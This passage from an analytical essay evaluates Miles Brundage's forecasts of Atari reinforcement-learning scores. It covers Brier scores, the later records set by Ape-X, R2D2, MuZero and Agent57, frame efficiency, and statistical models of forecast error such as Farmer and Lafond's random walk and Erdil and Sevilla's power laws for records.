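Horgan and colleagues' experiments support Bellemare's point. They trained Ape-X on six games for 35 hours with between 8 and 256 actors, without changing the network, the learning rule or the number of updates. Scores rose consistently with the number of actors. To test whether this was only because more actors fill the memory with more recent experience, they had 32 actors store each step eight times, so that the memory turned over as fast as it did with 256. The scores didn't match those achieved with 256 actors. Playing more, and more varied, games raised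 the score without any improvement in the algorithm.

There is also a reasonable argument for counting Ape-X, because extra data only helps an algorithm that can learn from it. Dorner points out that DQN would have taken prohibitively long to train on billions of frames, and that its learning curve gives little reason to expect it to improve much. Bellemare himself saw a case for making these methods work on large distributed systems. Ape-X also does better than Rainbow when measured by wall-clock time, getting about twice the score in half the time. The blogger danieltakeshi (2019), in *Distributed PER, Ape-X DQfD, and Kickstarting Deep RL*, was impressed by this but doubted whether the comparison was fair, because a system with more machines running in parallel collects more experience per hour.

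Per-game tuning also uses extra resources. If each of UNREAL's 50 trial runs took the 250 million frames that Horgan and colleagues list for the system, the search used 12.5 billion frames per game, more than half of what Ape-X used. Brundage excluded UNREAL because of its tuning but accepted Ape-X despite its very large number of training frames. His definition of the score justifies treating them differently, but both systems got much of their advantage from running the games many more times.

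Whether to count Ape-X depends on the purpose of the forecast. It should count in a forecast of the highest published score, because researchers with large budgets will use them. To measure how fast learning algorithms are improving, a reader should compare agents with equal budgets, and by that measure Brundage's forecasts were far too high. A chart of scores by date can't separate better algorithms from larger budgets. DQN, Prioritized Dueling, C51 and Rainbow all trained on 200 million frames with one graphics processor, so a forecaster couldn't have predicted the hundredfold increase in data in 2017 from their scores.

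### The Brier score

Brundage calculated a Brier score of 0.22 for his 2017 forecasts, only slightly better than the 0.25 he would have gotten by always saying 50%. His calculation has 12 terms. One is for a forecast that two particular techniques would contribute to an impressive advance in transfer learning. There was no such advance, so he marked the forecast as not applicable and wrote that it shouldn't count against him, but he counted it as a failure in the calculation. The other 11 forecasts are as follows.

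| Forecast for 2017 | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Atari median 300–500% | 80% | true | 0.04 |
| Best Atari median 400–500% | 60% | true | 0.16 |
| Best Atari mean 1,500–4,000% | 60% | true | 0.16 |
| No human-level AI | 95% | true | 0.0025 |
| Superhuman score on Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | false | 0.49 |
| Superhuman scores in Labyrinth, a set of 3D environments | 60% | true | 0.16 |
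| Impressive advance in transfer learning | 70% | false | 0.49 |
| Speech recognition essentially solved | 60% | false | 0.36 |
| No human beats DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo | 90% | true | 0.01 |
| Deep learning in a top-three StarCraft program | 60% | false | 0.36 |
| Matching the agent A3C on Atari with 5% of its data | 70% | true | 0.09 |

The squared errors of the 11 forecasts add up to 2.32, which gives a Brier score of 0.21. The three Atari score forecasts average 0.12 and the other eight about 0.25. Two of those eight, on human-level AI and AlphaGo, were nearly certain to come true, and Brundage called them freebies. The remaining six average 0.325, which is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by saying 50% every time.

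The total depends on a few disputed judgments. If the Atari scores must come from human starts, the 400–500% forecast fails and the total rises to 0.23. If agents must have equal computing power, all three score forecasts fail, as Bellemare believed, and the total rises to 0.30. Those three forecasts then average 0.45, which makes them Brundage's worst group instead of his best.

Even the verdict on A3C was uncertain. Brundage judged by eye from a chart in the Rainbow paper that Rainbow had matched A3C's final score after about 10 million frames, or 5% of Rainbow's own training. Bellemare at first assumed that A3C had trained on 320 million frames, in which case Rainbow needed 7–8% as much data and narrowly missed the target. He then compared figures from two other papers, concluded that A3C had used about a billion frames, and changed his answer to yes. If he and Brundage had settled on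 no, the total would have been 0.25.

Even a forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right can't expect a low Brier score if most of them are between 60% and 80%, as Brundage's were. An event correctly given a 60% chance, for example, has an expected squared error of 0.24. If all 11 of his probabilities were exactly right, his expected Brier score would be 0.19 and the expected number of true forecasts 7.75. By his own grading, he scored 0.21 and seven forecasts were true, so his probabilities were close to accurate. With equal computing power, only four of the 11 would be true, and he would have been badly overconfident.

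The 0.12 for the Atari scores is weak evidence of skill. The two median forecasts depend on the same number, and any median between 400% and 500% makes both true. That leaves two separate outcomes, the median and the mean, which both depend on progress on the same games. If these outcomes were independent, all three forecasts would come true 36% of the time under Brundage's probabilities, and 9% of the time if each outcome had only a 30% chance. The result therefore favors Brundage's probabilities over the 30% chances by four to one, which is modest support even if the verdicts are right.

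### What Brundage concluded

Brundage remained impressed by simple extrapolation. Where he had no numerical trend to extend, he had relied on expert opinion, gut feeling and the popularity of a research area, which he thought were poorer guides. He had relied too much on a few optimistic experts in his forecasts for speech recognition and Montezuma's Revenge. On transfer learning, he had taken enthusiasm as a sign of imminent success, but researchers often work on a problem because it is hard.

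The Labyrinth forecast also fits this pattern. DeepMind's best agent had a mean score of 87% of human level and a median of 92%, and Brundage predicted that both figures would pass 120%. He calculated that the mean reached 165% and the median 133.5% on the same 13 tasks. But Brundage knew the Atari research well and knew little about speech recognition, so we can't tell from his results whether extrapolation or knowledge of the field helped him more.

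He also noticed that all his errors were overestimates of progress. He explained this partly by pointing out that several forecasts predicted a system would pass some level and set no upper limit, so they could only fail by being too optimistic. This applies to all four failures in the table. Only the Atari ranges had a numerical upper limit, and he graded those as true.

Brundage's 2016 forecast for the median score was too high for systems that used the same settings on all games, and his 2017 forecasts were too high when computing power was held equal. But in January 2017 he found that the best mean score had grown faster than even the exponential curve on his April 2016 chart. He had published no forecast for the mean that year, so his record doesn't include this underestimate.

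### Compared with a forecast of no change

A useful extrapolation should do better than assuming that the record won't change. For the median with no-op starts, a forecaster who expected no change could have predicted 172%, Prioritized Dueling's score, in both years. The table below uses the middle of Brundage's range (220% for 2016 and 400% for 2017) as his forecast.

| Results that count | Best median at year's end | Error of "no change" | Error of Brundage's midpoint |
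|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, same settings on all games | 172% | 0 points | 48 points too high |
| 2016, tuning allowed | 331% | 159 points too low | 111 points too low |
| 2017, same settings, 200 million frames | 223% | 51 points too low | 177 points too high |
| 2017, same settings, any number of frames | 434% | 262 points too low | 34 points too low |

Brundage's forecasts are closer than a no-change forecast in the rows where researchers could tune for each game or collect far more data. The no-change forecast is closer in the rows with fixed settings and a standard budget. This doesn't depend on using midpoints, since even the nearest end of Brundage's range is 18 points too high in the first row and 77 in the third.

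Scoring the probabilities gives the same reversal. Suppose a skeptic had given each of the three 2017 ranges a 20% chance. Brundage graded all three forecasts as true, which gives him a Brier score of 0.12 and the skeptic 0.64. With equal computing power, all three would be false, and Brundage would score 0.45 and the skeptic 0.04.

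## Where the Atari curves went after 2017

At the end of 2017, a forecaster who counted only untuned agents with no-op starts had two year-end records for the median score, 172% for 2016 and Ape-X's 434% for 2017. A straight line through these points rises by 262 percentage points a year, while an exponential curve multiplies the score by about 2.52 (434/172) each year. The table compares both extrapolations with the later records, using scores listed in *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020).

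| End of | Linear | Exponential | Record median | Record holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 696% | 1,095% | 1,936% | R2D2 |
| 2019 | 958% | 2,763% | 2,382% | MuZero |
| 2020 | 1,220% | 6,970% | 2,382% | MuZero |

Agent57, which came out in March 2020, had a median of 1,933% and so didn't set a record.

In 2018, the record was 77% above even the exponential curve, well outside the range between the two curves. The record fell within the range in the next two years, but by then the range was too wide to be much use. For the end of 2020, its top was almost six times its bottom. Neither curve had the right shape, because the record more than quadrupled in 2018, rose by 23% in 2019 and didn't move in 2020.

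All three agents came from DeepMind. R2D2 kept Ape-X's many actors and one learner, and added a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier screens. MuZero learns a model of each game that predicts rewards, good moves and the value of a position, and searches ahead in this model before it acts. Agent57 builds on R2D2 and learns 32 ways of playing, from very exploratory to purely score-seeking, with a bonus reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. At the start of each training or test game, a controller chooses one of the 32, favoring those that have recently scored well.

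Even the records are uncertain. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser et al., 2019), which introduced MuZero, reports a median score of 2,041% for MuZero and 1,921% for R2D2. By these figures, the record rose by only 6% in 2019. Different reference scores may explain the gap.

### How much one entry matters

The forecaster could easily have started from UNREAL, using either its 250% on Brundage's chart or its no-op score of 331%. The next table repeats the calculation with each score as the end-of-2016 record, keeping Ape-X's 434% for 2017. Each range runs from the linear to the exponential forecast.

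| Record for the end of 2016 | End of 2018 | End of 2019 | End of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 172% (Prioritized Dueling) | 696–1,095% | 958–2,763% | 1,220–6,970% |
| 250% (UNREAL, human starts) | 618–753% | 802–1,308% | 986–2,271% |
| 331% (UNREAL, no-op starts) | 537–569% | 640–746% | 743–978% |

Changing the first entry from 172% to 250% cuts the exponential forecast for 2020 by two-thirds. All three ranges in the second row are then too low, although the last would be right if MuZero's median was 2,041%. A forecaster starting from 331% would have expected less than 1,000% in 2020, well under half the actual record.

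Two points are the minimum for a curve. A careful forecaster would have used more, but the earlier points would have helped little because they came from agents given the standard 200 million frames.

### More frames and better algorithms

Dorner fitted exponential curves to the record medians from 2015 onwards. The record doubled about every 12 months with no limit on frames, and about every 23 months among agents trained on 200 million frames. The number of frames in the largest training runs doubled about every 7 months, growing 450-fold in five years. It rose from DQN's 200 million to about 90 billion, which is more than 47 years of continuous play per game.

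Since the unrestricted record grew twice as fast, Dorner attributes roughly half of its growth to additional frames and the other half to better algorithms and more computation per frame. The extra frames account for the difference between the two growth rates, 1/12 − 1/23, or about 0.04 doublings of the score a month. The number of frames doubles every 7 months, so each doubling of frames adds about 0.28 doublings of the score, a gain of roughly 21%.

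R2D2's scores give nearly the same result. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (Fan and Xiao, 2022) lists R2D2 at 1,342% after 10 billion frames, and Schrittwieser and colleagues list it at 1,921% after 37.5 billion, which is again a gain of about 21% per doubling of frames. The close agreement is probably partly luck, because the two scores come from different tables.

At this rate, extra frames explain little of the jump in 2018. R2D2 trained on 64% more frames than Ape-X, which should have raised the median by about 15%, but the median rose by 346%. The 10-billion-frame R2D2 scored three times as high as Ape-X with less than half the data. MuZero then set its record with only 20 billion frames. Brundage's forecast for 2017 came true mainly because of resources, but a forecaster who expected resources to drive progress in 2018 as well would have been wrong.

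Dorner warns that the slopes are uncertain because there are so few points, especially on the unrestricted curve. Both fits also use only the dates on which the record rose, so they can give a short doubling time despite long periods without progress. The 12-month figure therefore averages over very different years and would have predicted progress in any single year poorly.

### Later results at 200 million frames

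The 23-month trend is closer to a measure of better algorithms because it keeps the number of frames fixed, though network size and computing power can still vary. By November 2019, the best agent with that number of frames was MuZero Reanalyze, with a median of 731%. This version of MuZero learns more from the same frames by repeating its search on old games with the latest network.

Fan and Xiao's best agent, GDI-H3, is also designed to get more out of a fixed number of frames. It chooses among many ways of playing based on how well each has been working, so it spends fewer frames on unpromising ones. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, which learns to predict what its actions will lead to and practices largely on these predictions. The next table extends the 23-month trend from two starting points, Rainbow's 223%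 in October 2017 and MuZero Reanalyze's 731%.

| Agent | Median | Trend from Rainbow | Trend from MuZero Reanalyze |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero Reanalyze, November 2019 | 731% | 470% | 731% |
| GDI-H3, mid-2022 | 1,146% | 1,210% | 1,860% |
| DreamerV3, early 2023 | 830% | 1,490% | 2,300% |

GDI-H3 is almost exactly on the trend if the trend starts from Rainbow, and 38% below it if the trend starts from MuZero Reanalyze. No one could have made the Rainbow forecast in 2017, although it looks like a success for extrapolation, because Dorner estimated the 23 months partly from 2018 and 2019 results.

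Growth in the record median had also slowed by 2022. Fan and Xiao list Muesli, a DeepMind agent from 2021, with a median of 1,077%, so GDI-H3 improved the record by only 6%. GDI-H3's mean was 9,620%, nearly four times Muesli's 2,538%. A second version, GDI-I3, had three times Muesli's mean but a lower median, 833%. A forecaster would have seen rapid progress in 2022 on a chart of means but very little on a chart of medians.

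DreamerV3's 830% is below the earlier record, but Hafner and colleagues used sticky actions, while Dorner's trend is for no-op starts. Rainbow's median score fell by 38% when Toromanoff and colleagues retrained it under rules that included sticky actions. If DreamerV3 lost as much, it would have scored about 1,300% under the old rules, which would have been a record. The effect may be much smaller for newer agents, though. Hafner and colleagues list MuZero at 693% with sticky actions, only 5% below MuZero Reanalyze's 731%, although the two may not be the same version. DreamerV3's score therefore doesn't show whether the 23-month trend continued.

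### Why the median stopped being informative

The agent with the best median in 2019 was also one of the worst at the hardest games. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues showed this by adding percentiles and a capped mean. To calculate the capped mean, they count every score above 100% as 100% and every negative score as 0%, then average over the 57 games. An agent can raise its capped mean only by improving on games where it is below the human reference.

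| | R2D2 | MuZero | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,622% | 5,662% | 4,766% |
| Median | 1,936% | 2,382% | 1,933% |
| 10th percentile | 115% | 76% | 184% |
| 5th percentile | 50% | 0.03% | 117% |
| Capped mean | 94.3% | 89.9% | 100% |
| Games above the human reference | 52 | 51 | 57 |

MuZero fell far short of the human on the six games where it didn't beat them. Its capped mean of 89.9% over 57 games leaves a total shortfall of about 575 percentage points, all from those six games, so its average score on them was about 4%. On Venture, it did no better than random play. Because scores are capped at 100%, higher scores on the other 51 games wouldn't have raised the mean.

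Agent57 passed the human reference on 51 games within its first 5 billion frames, then needed up to 78 billion for the remaining six. Several of these, including Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, may require hundreds of actions before the first reward. The last was Skiing, in which the player goes downhill through gates and gets a five-second penalty for each one missed. The penalty appears only in the final score, so the agent has to work out which of its many earlier actions caused it. Agent57 learned to do this after the equivalent of 41 years of continuous play.

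After Agent57's result, the capped mean could no longer show progress, because no agent can score more than 100% on it. The uncapped median could still rise, but it no longer measured what researchers were trying to improve. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues argued for concentrating on the games where progress had been slowest and for reducing the amount of data agents needed.

Agents with smaller budgets still failed on many of the same games. DreamerV3 had a higher median than MuZero under the same rules, but it scored below the human reference on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Skiing and Solaris. On Skiing it did worse than random play, with a normalized score of about −101%.

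### Was the curve close to its ceiling?

Human world records, though only a rough guide, suggest that the median still had room to rise when it flattened. In Hafner and colleagues' table, those records have a median of 3,716% on the usual scale. MuZero's median of 2,382% was 64% of that, so it would have had to grow by more than half to match the human figure.

A logistic curve with this ceiling is only 14% too high for 2020, while the exponential is almost three times too high. Drawn through 172% and 434%, the logistic curve gives 984% for the end of 2018, 1,841% for 2019 and 2,705% for 2020. But it missed the jump in 2018, and it did well later partly because research priorities changed, which is unrelated to any ceiling. It also keeps rising towards 3,716%, while MuZero's record stood through 2020. A forecaster in 2017 would have had to look up the records game by game, since Toromanoff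 and colleagues didn't publish their comparison until 2019.

The 3,716% figure isn't a strict limit. By Fan and Xiao's count, Agent57 beat the human record on 18 games and GDI-H3 on 22. On other games, the rules impose a much lower limit. The best possible score on Skiing is −3,272, while random play gets −17,098 and the human reference gets −4,337. The highest possible normalized score is therefore 13,826/12,761, or 108%. Pong ends when one side has 21 points, which limits an agent to about 117%. The ceiling on the median depends on which game is in the middle, and that changes as agents improve.

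### Counting frames instead of points

Another way to measure progress is to fix the score and count the frames an agent needs to reach it. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) does this for MEME, a successor to Agent57. MEME beat the human reference on all 57 games within 390 million frames, while Agent57 needed 78 billion. The reduction varied widely by game. MEME needed one-ninth as many frames as Agent57 on Road Runner and 1/721 as many on Skiing, so a large part of the 200-fold improvement comes from speeding up Skiing, Agent57's slowest game.

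These two results are about two and a half years apart, so the number of frames halved roughly every four months. If this continued for another two and a half years, an agent would need only 2 million frames, or nine hours of play, to master all 57 games. Nothing in the data supports extrapolating that far, and the number of frames needed has a lower limit, just as scores have an upper limit. Dorner gives a similar warning about a simulated walking task, where extending the trend implies that an agent would learn to walk from a single frame of experience within six and a half years.

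Dorner estimated that the number of frames needed to match an older Atari agent's median score halved every 10 to 18 months, depending on the agent. The estimates also depend on how one fits the curve. For C51's level, Dorner's main method gives a halving time of 18 months. Using only the dates of new records gives 1.2 months, and treating the record as a continuous line up to August 2020 gives 43 months. The record had changed only once in three years, so the result depended almost entirely on the fitting method and could be as arbitrary as a curve drawn by eye.

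The curves also depend on what researchers are trying to improve. Rainbow, first tested in 2017, became more than ten times as efficient in its use of frames, on a smaller set of games, when other researchers retuned its settings for short training runs. The algorithm was essentially the same, though on a chart the change would look like a 2019 breakthrough. Rainbow's original designers aimed for a high final score, so they had little reason to save frames.

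Atari 100k explicitly tests how efficiently agents learn, allowing them two hours of play per game. Hafner and colleagues report a median score of 49% for DreamerV3 and 109% for EfficientZero, a relative of MuZero. The scores are not directly comparable, because EfficientZero resets games early and changes the standard setup in other ways. Kapturowski and colleagues doubt that an agent can learn some of the hardest games from so little play, and think the limit encourages researchers to concentrate on the easier ones.

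The 2025 and 2026 Atari studies discussed earlier, by Blüml and colleagues and by Tanaka and Mahmood, measure robustness and variation between runs instead of record scores, so neither adds a point to Brundage's curve.

### The 2016 expert survey

Brundage's first forecasts came in the same year as a large survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. One question asked when it would be feasible for AI to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. The task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. *Atari early* (Grace 2020) reports that the median answer was a 10% chance by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026. The survey had 352 respondents, but each saw only some of the questions, and only 19 and 20 people answered the two versions of this one.

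The day after DeepMind announced Agent57, Grace judged it "more likely than not" that the task was already feasible. That would be about six years before the date by which the experts gave it a 50% chance. The main doubt was whether 57 games could represent "all Atari games", of which there are hundreds. Grace thought they probably could, because Bellemare and colleagues had chosen 50 of them at random from a list of 123 suitable games. The human standard was also fairly modest. The professional tester had about two hours of practice per game, and Grace easily found higher scores online.

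Levermore (2023) graded 32 of the survey's milestones and reached the opposite verdict on this one, marking it as not achieved by February 2023. He counted only what labs had publicly shown, and no lab had shown an agent beating professionals on every Atari game ever made. The milestone's literal wording supports Levermore, but Grace's reading seems closer to what the respondents were forecasting, because the survey asked about feasibility and they probably had the standard benchmark in mind.

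This one verdict changes the experts' overall result. Levermore gave their median forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. He treated the Atari forecast as a 10% chance, which adds a squared error of 0.01 if the milestone is unmet and 0.81 if it is met. Because the score is an average over 32 milestones, counting this one as met raises it to 0.24, barely better than forecasting 50% every time. One event is still weak evidence that the experts were too cautious, because one in ten events given a 10% chance should happen.

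A forecaster extending the median couldn't have answered the experts' question, because the milestone depends on an agent's worst game. A chart of the number of games above the human reference would have been more useful. Schaul and colleagues' best agent beat the human on 33 games in November 2015, and R2D2 did so on 52 in September 2018. A straight line through these points reaches 57 in June 2019, nine months before Agent57. To draw this line, the forecaster would have had to ignore that the first score used human starts and that earlier agents had made the least progress on the last five games.

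## How large the error is and how it grows with lead time

### Measuring a miss

A miss of 50 percentage points matters much more when an Atari median is at 100% than when it is at 2,000%. If a score's ceiling is far away, a ratio is the fairer measure of error. Forecasts of 200% and 800% for a result of 400% are both off by a factor of 2. In logarithms, they miss by ln 2, or 0.69, in opposite directions, and a forecaster can add and average such differences.

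Ratios are a poor measure of forecast error on a test with a maximum score of 100%, because a forecast of 90% can't be too low by more than a factor of 1.11. Percentage points work better, but they can mislead near 100%, where going from 98% to 99% halves the remaining errors but counts as only one point. Some researchers therefore use the odds of a correct answer, which double between 98% and 99%, just as they do between 50% and 67%. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The gap between the two scores is roughly the same for all six systems in log-odds, but not in percentages.

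The size of a forecast error also depends on the version of the benchmark. Costa compared seven systems on the old and new versions of METR's time horizon and found a slope of about 1.2 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.39. At that slope, a factor of 4 between two systems on the old version becomes about 5.3 on the new one, and a forecast error would grow in the same way.

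### A random walk with drift

The method Brundage pointed to for calculating error bars comes from *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) by Farmer and Lafond. They developed it for the falling costs of technologies, but the mathematics is the same for a rising score.

Let y be the natural logarithm of the score. Each year it changes by a constant amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation K, the yearly volatility:

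y(t + 1) = y(t) + μ + shock

The shocks turn this exponential growth into a random walk, in which every shock has a permanent effect. A breakthrough that raises the record by half this year also raises the starting point for next year. People who fit an exponential curve through scattered points usually assume instead that the score will return to the curve after each shock.

The forecaster doesn't know the trend μ, so they estimate it as the average of the last m yearly changes. The values in between cancel out, so the estimate is the latest y minus the y of m years ago, divided by m, and it depends only on those two values. This is one reason replacing a single early Atari record changed the later forecasts so much.

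To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster adds τ times the estimated drift to the latest y. The error is then

error = τ × (μ − estimated μ) + the sum of the next τ shocks

Each shock has variance K², so τ independent shocks have variance τK². The estimated drift is an average of m changes, so its variance is K²/m, and multiplying it by τ multiplies the variance by τ². The first part of the error comes from past shocks and the second from future ones. If past and future shocks are independent, the variances add up:

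error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ would remain even if the forecaster knew the true trend. If it were the only term, the typical error would grow with the square root of the lead time, so a four-year forecast would be twice as uncertain as a one-year forecast. The term τ²/m comes from extending a slightly wrong slope further into the future. The two terms are equal when the lead time is as long as the past record (τ = m). At longer lead times, the wrong slope matters more, and the error grows almost in proportion to the lead time.

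The forecaster must also estimate K from the same few changes. If those years happened to be calm, the estimate is too low and the error bars are too narrow. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond replace the normal distribution with Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives large errors a higher probability. Measured in units of the estimated K, the expected squared error is then

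(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The first factor is 1.07 with 33 past changes (m = 33), 2 when m = 5, and 3 when m = 4. At m = 3, the expected squared error is infinite.

Suppose K is 0.5 and the forecaster has five yearly records, and therefore four changes. The table shows the 80% prediction interval for the score, as a factor above or below the central forecast.

| Lead time | Error variance | 80% band if K is known | 80% band if K is an estimate |
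|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.31 | factor of 2.0 | factor of 2.5 |
| 2 years | 0.75 | factor of 3.0 | factor of 4.1 |
| 3 years | 1.31 | factor of 4.3 | factor of 6.5 |
| 5 years | 2.81 | factor of 8.6 | factor of 15.6 |

With an estimated K, a central forecast of 400% has a band of 160–1,000% after one year and about 60–2,600% after three. Someone extending a curve by eye would rarely draw a band that wide.

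### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected cost data for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and milk, and kept the 53 that had become significantly cheaper. For each possible date in the past, they forecast later costs from the five yearly changes before that date. This gave them 6,391 forecasts with lead times of up to 20 years.

The errors grew with lead time about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted at every lead time, so a typical error was about 1.4 times the predicted one. Farmer and Lafond explain the larger errors by correlation between successive changes, meaning that an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. They chose a correlation of about 0.45 between one year's change and the next to fit the errors, and the individual cost series suggest a weaker correlation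 on average, so the match is less impressive than a prediction made in advance. In the example above, their formula for correlated changes would widen the three-year band from a factor of 6.5 to about 10, though the formula is only approximate with so few data points.

The errors fell steadily as the history lengthened from 4 to 16 past changes, so these trends were stable enough for old data to remain useful. Progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at the longest lead times, but the forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead.

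The errors in this test are probably smaller than a real forecaster's would have been, which matters for benchmarks. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement over their whole history, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies to drop, and dropping them removed some of the cases in which a promising trend stalled or reversed.

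They also applied the method to solar modules, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year, using a K of 0.15 and 33 past changes. If the trend continued from 2013 to 2030, the price would fall by a factor of about 5.5. Assuming correlated changes, the standard deviation of the error over those 17 years is a factor of about 2.8. This implies roughly a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

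### Was Brundage's range too narrow?

Brundage's 80% range of 300–500% is centered on 387% on a ratio scale and extends by a factor of 1.3 either way. An 80% range this narrow one year ahead would require a K of about 0.14 if he estimated the trend from four past changes, and 0.20 even if he had known the trend exactly.

The Atari records were far more volatile. For untuned agents with no-op starts and any number of frames, the best median at the end of each year from 2015 to 2020 was 172%, 172%, 434%, 1,936%, 2,382% and 2,382%. The natural logarithm of the record rose by 0, 0.93, 1.50, 0.21 and 0 from year to year, with a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.66, which is the estimate of K. The estimate falls to 0.44 without the 2018 jump, and to 0.59 if UNREAL's tuned 331% counts as the 2016 record.

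With K at 0.66 and five past changes, an 80% band one year ahead extends a factor of 3 either way. A range as narrow as 300–500% would deserve a probability of about 25%, even if it were well placed, so it was much too narrow for the confidence the forecaster gave it. Ape-X's score of 434% fell inside the range, but with a 25% chance of that happening, it is only weak evidence that the range was wide enough.

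Most of these data come from after the forecast. In January 2017, only the first of the five changes was complete, and a forecaster can't estimate volatility from a single change. But Farmer and Lafond had found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable. A straight line through their data gives K as 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. Improving from the 250% on Brundage's chart to the middle of his range requires a yearly rate of 0.44, close to the 0.45 for computer memory chips. By this rule K would be 0.35, and the 80% band with four past changes would be a factor of 1.9 either way, or roughly 200–740%.

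His 60% range for the mean, 1,500–4,000%, was more realistic. It implies a K of 0.58 if he knew the trend, or 0.45 with four past changes, which is close to the volatility of the medians. But the mean may well have been more volatile, because a single game could dominate it.

### Why record scores don't fit the model

A record can't fall, but a random walk with an average growth of 0.53 and a K of 0.66 would fall in about one year in five. The factor-of-3 band around 387% reaches down to 127%, well below the 172% that agents had already achieved. A forecaster can correct this by cutting the band off at the current record and assigning the probability below it to "no change".

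Records also come in jumps. Two of the five yearly Atari changes were exactly zero, which would almost never happen in the model. After several years without a new record, all the changes are zero, so the estimated K is zero and the error band has no width, even though the next record could be a big one.

A third difference is that each record is the best of many attempts, so it probably includes some luck. A lucky record makes this year's change larger and the next one smaller, because later systems have to beat an inflated score. This works against the positive correlation that Farmer and Lafond found in costs. The record also depends on how many groups are trying, so it may stop rising if interest in the benchmark fades, even though the methods keep improving.

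The simplest theory of records treats every attempt as a random draw from the same distribution. If one attempt in ten would beat the current record, the next record takes ten attempts on average. The new record will be somewhere in the top 10% of attempts, on average at the 5% mark, and a record at that mark takes an average of 20 attempts to beat. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, prove that in the long run the number of attempts before each record grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) from one record to the next. At a constant rate of attempts, records would soon become extremely rare.

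The gaps between records in their data instead stay constant or lengthen only slowly, so either people are making more and more attempts, or the attempts are getting better. Both are plausible in machine learning, since research groups build on each other's work. But a theory in which both can change freely fits any series of records, so it doesn't help a forecaster much.

### Records in speedrunning and machine learning

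Erdil and Sevilla collected 1,731 world records in 25 categories of video game speedrunning, where players try to finish a game as fast as possible and log their records publicly. They then applied what they learned to 1,552 improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks, up to November 2021. Speedruns were a better place to look for a pattern because each category had at least 50 records, while no benchmark had more than 13 improvements.

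They found that improvements shrink according to a power law:

size of improvement number t = A × t^β × random factor

Here t counts records instead of years. The size of an improvement is the fall in the logarithm of the record time for speedruns, and the fall in the log-odds of an error for benchmarks. In the benchmark data, β is −0.57, so the typical improvement shrinks by about a third each time the number of records doubles. Over the first 50 records in each speedrunning category, β averages −0.93, so the typical improvement nearly halves with each doubling. The model estimates a separate A for each benchmark but assumes that the values come from a common distribution, so the estimate for a benchmark with only three or four records also draws on data from the others.

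For 254 benchmarks, Erdil and Sevilla held back the last improvement and predicted its size. Their average absolute error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no change. On a measure that gives more weight to large misses, their error was 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for no change. A version in which improvements shrink exponentially did almost as well on that measure (17.3%), so the benchmark data don't show which pattern is right.

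Beating the no-change forecast was easy in this test because Erdil and Sevilla only included cases in which the record improved, so that forecast was certain to be wrong all 254 times. Forecasting the record on a given date also requires predicting whether it will improve by then. Erdil and Sevilla tested this for speedruns by simulating both the gaps between records and the sizes of the improvements. Forecasting eight weeks ahead, they reduced the error from 3.99% to 3.17%. They report no such test for machine learning.

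Erdil and Sevilla's model also gives a rough idea of how often large jumps occur. Improvements vary so much around the trend that the top of a 95% range for the next one is about 54 times the bottom. An improvement ten times larger than recent ones should happen about once in 50 records. If records are independent, the chance of at least one such jump in the next ten is about 18%, too high for a forecaster to ignore. The model may underestimate this risk because it leaves out the abrupt switches from slow to fast progress seen in some speedruns, which were too few to study.

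Improvements were shrinking slowly, which suggested to them that most benchmarks were still far from their best possible scores. In their formula, the improvements add up to a finite total only if β is below −1. They expected progress to slow near the limit but saw no sign of this in the data.

### Why averages are easier to forecast

If the errors on different tasks are independent, some forecasts will be too high and others too low, and an average over the tasks cancels part of the error. Suppose a forecaster typically misses by 15 percentage points on a single task. With 25 independent tasks, the error of the average is 15/√25, or 3 points. When every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance for N tasks with individual error σ is

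σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

At a correlation of 0.5, the error with 25 tasks is 10.8 points, and no number of further tasks would bring it below 10.6.

Scores on different language-model benchmarks tend to move together. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that one common factor explains about 80% of the variance in benchmark scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports a similar figure, 76%. These percentages don't directly show how much averaging across benchmarks helps, because much of the common movement is general progress, which a good forecast already includes. Averaging reduces only the forecast errors that benchmarks don't share. It can reduce the error from a confusing answer format that affects one test, but not the error from a new training method that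 may raise nearly all scores at once.

Averaging forecasting methods does little to reduce error when the methods make similar errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts that extend the trend in costs over time with forecasts based on Wright's law, in which costs fall as total production grows. In the vast majority of cases, both miss in the same direction and by a similar amount.

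David Owen's 2024 paper *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* examines forecasts of scores based on the amount of computation used in training. Pimpale and colleagues later used Owen's adjustment for differences in how models are trained, and also tested forecasts based on release date. They sorted 38 language models into four groups by date, fitted curves to the earlier groups and predicted the best scores in the next group on six benchmarks.

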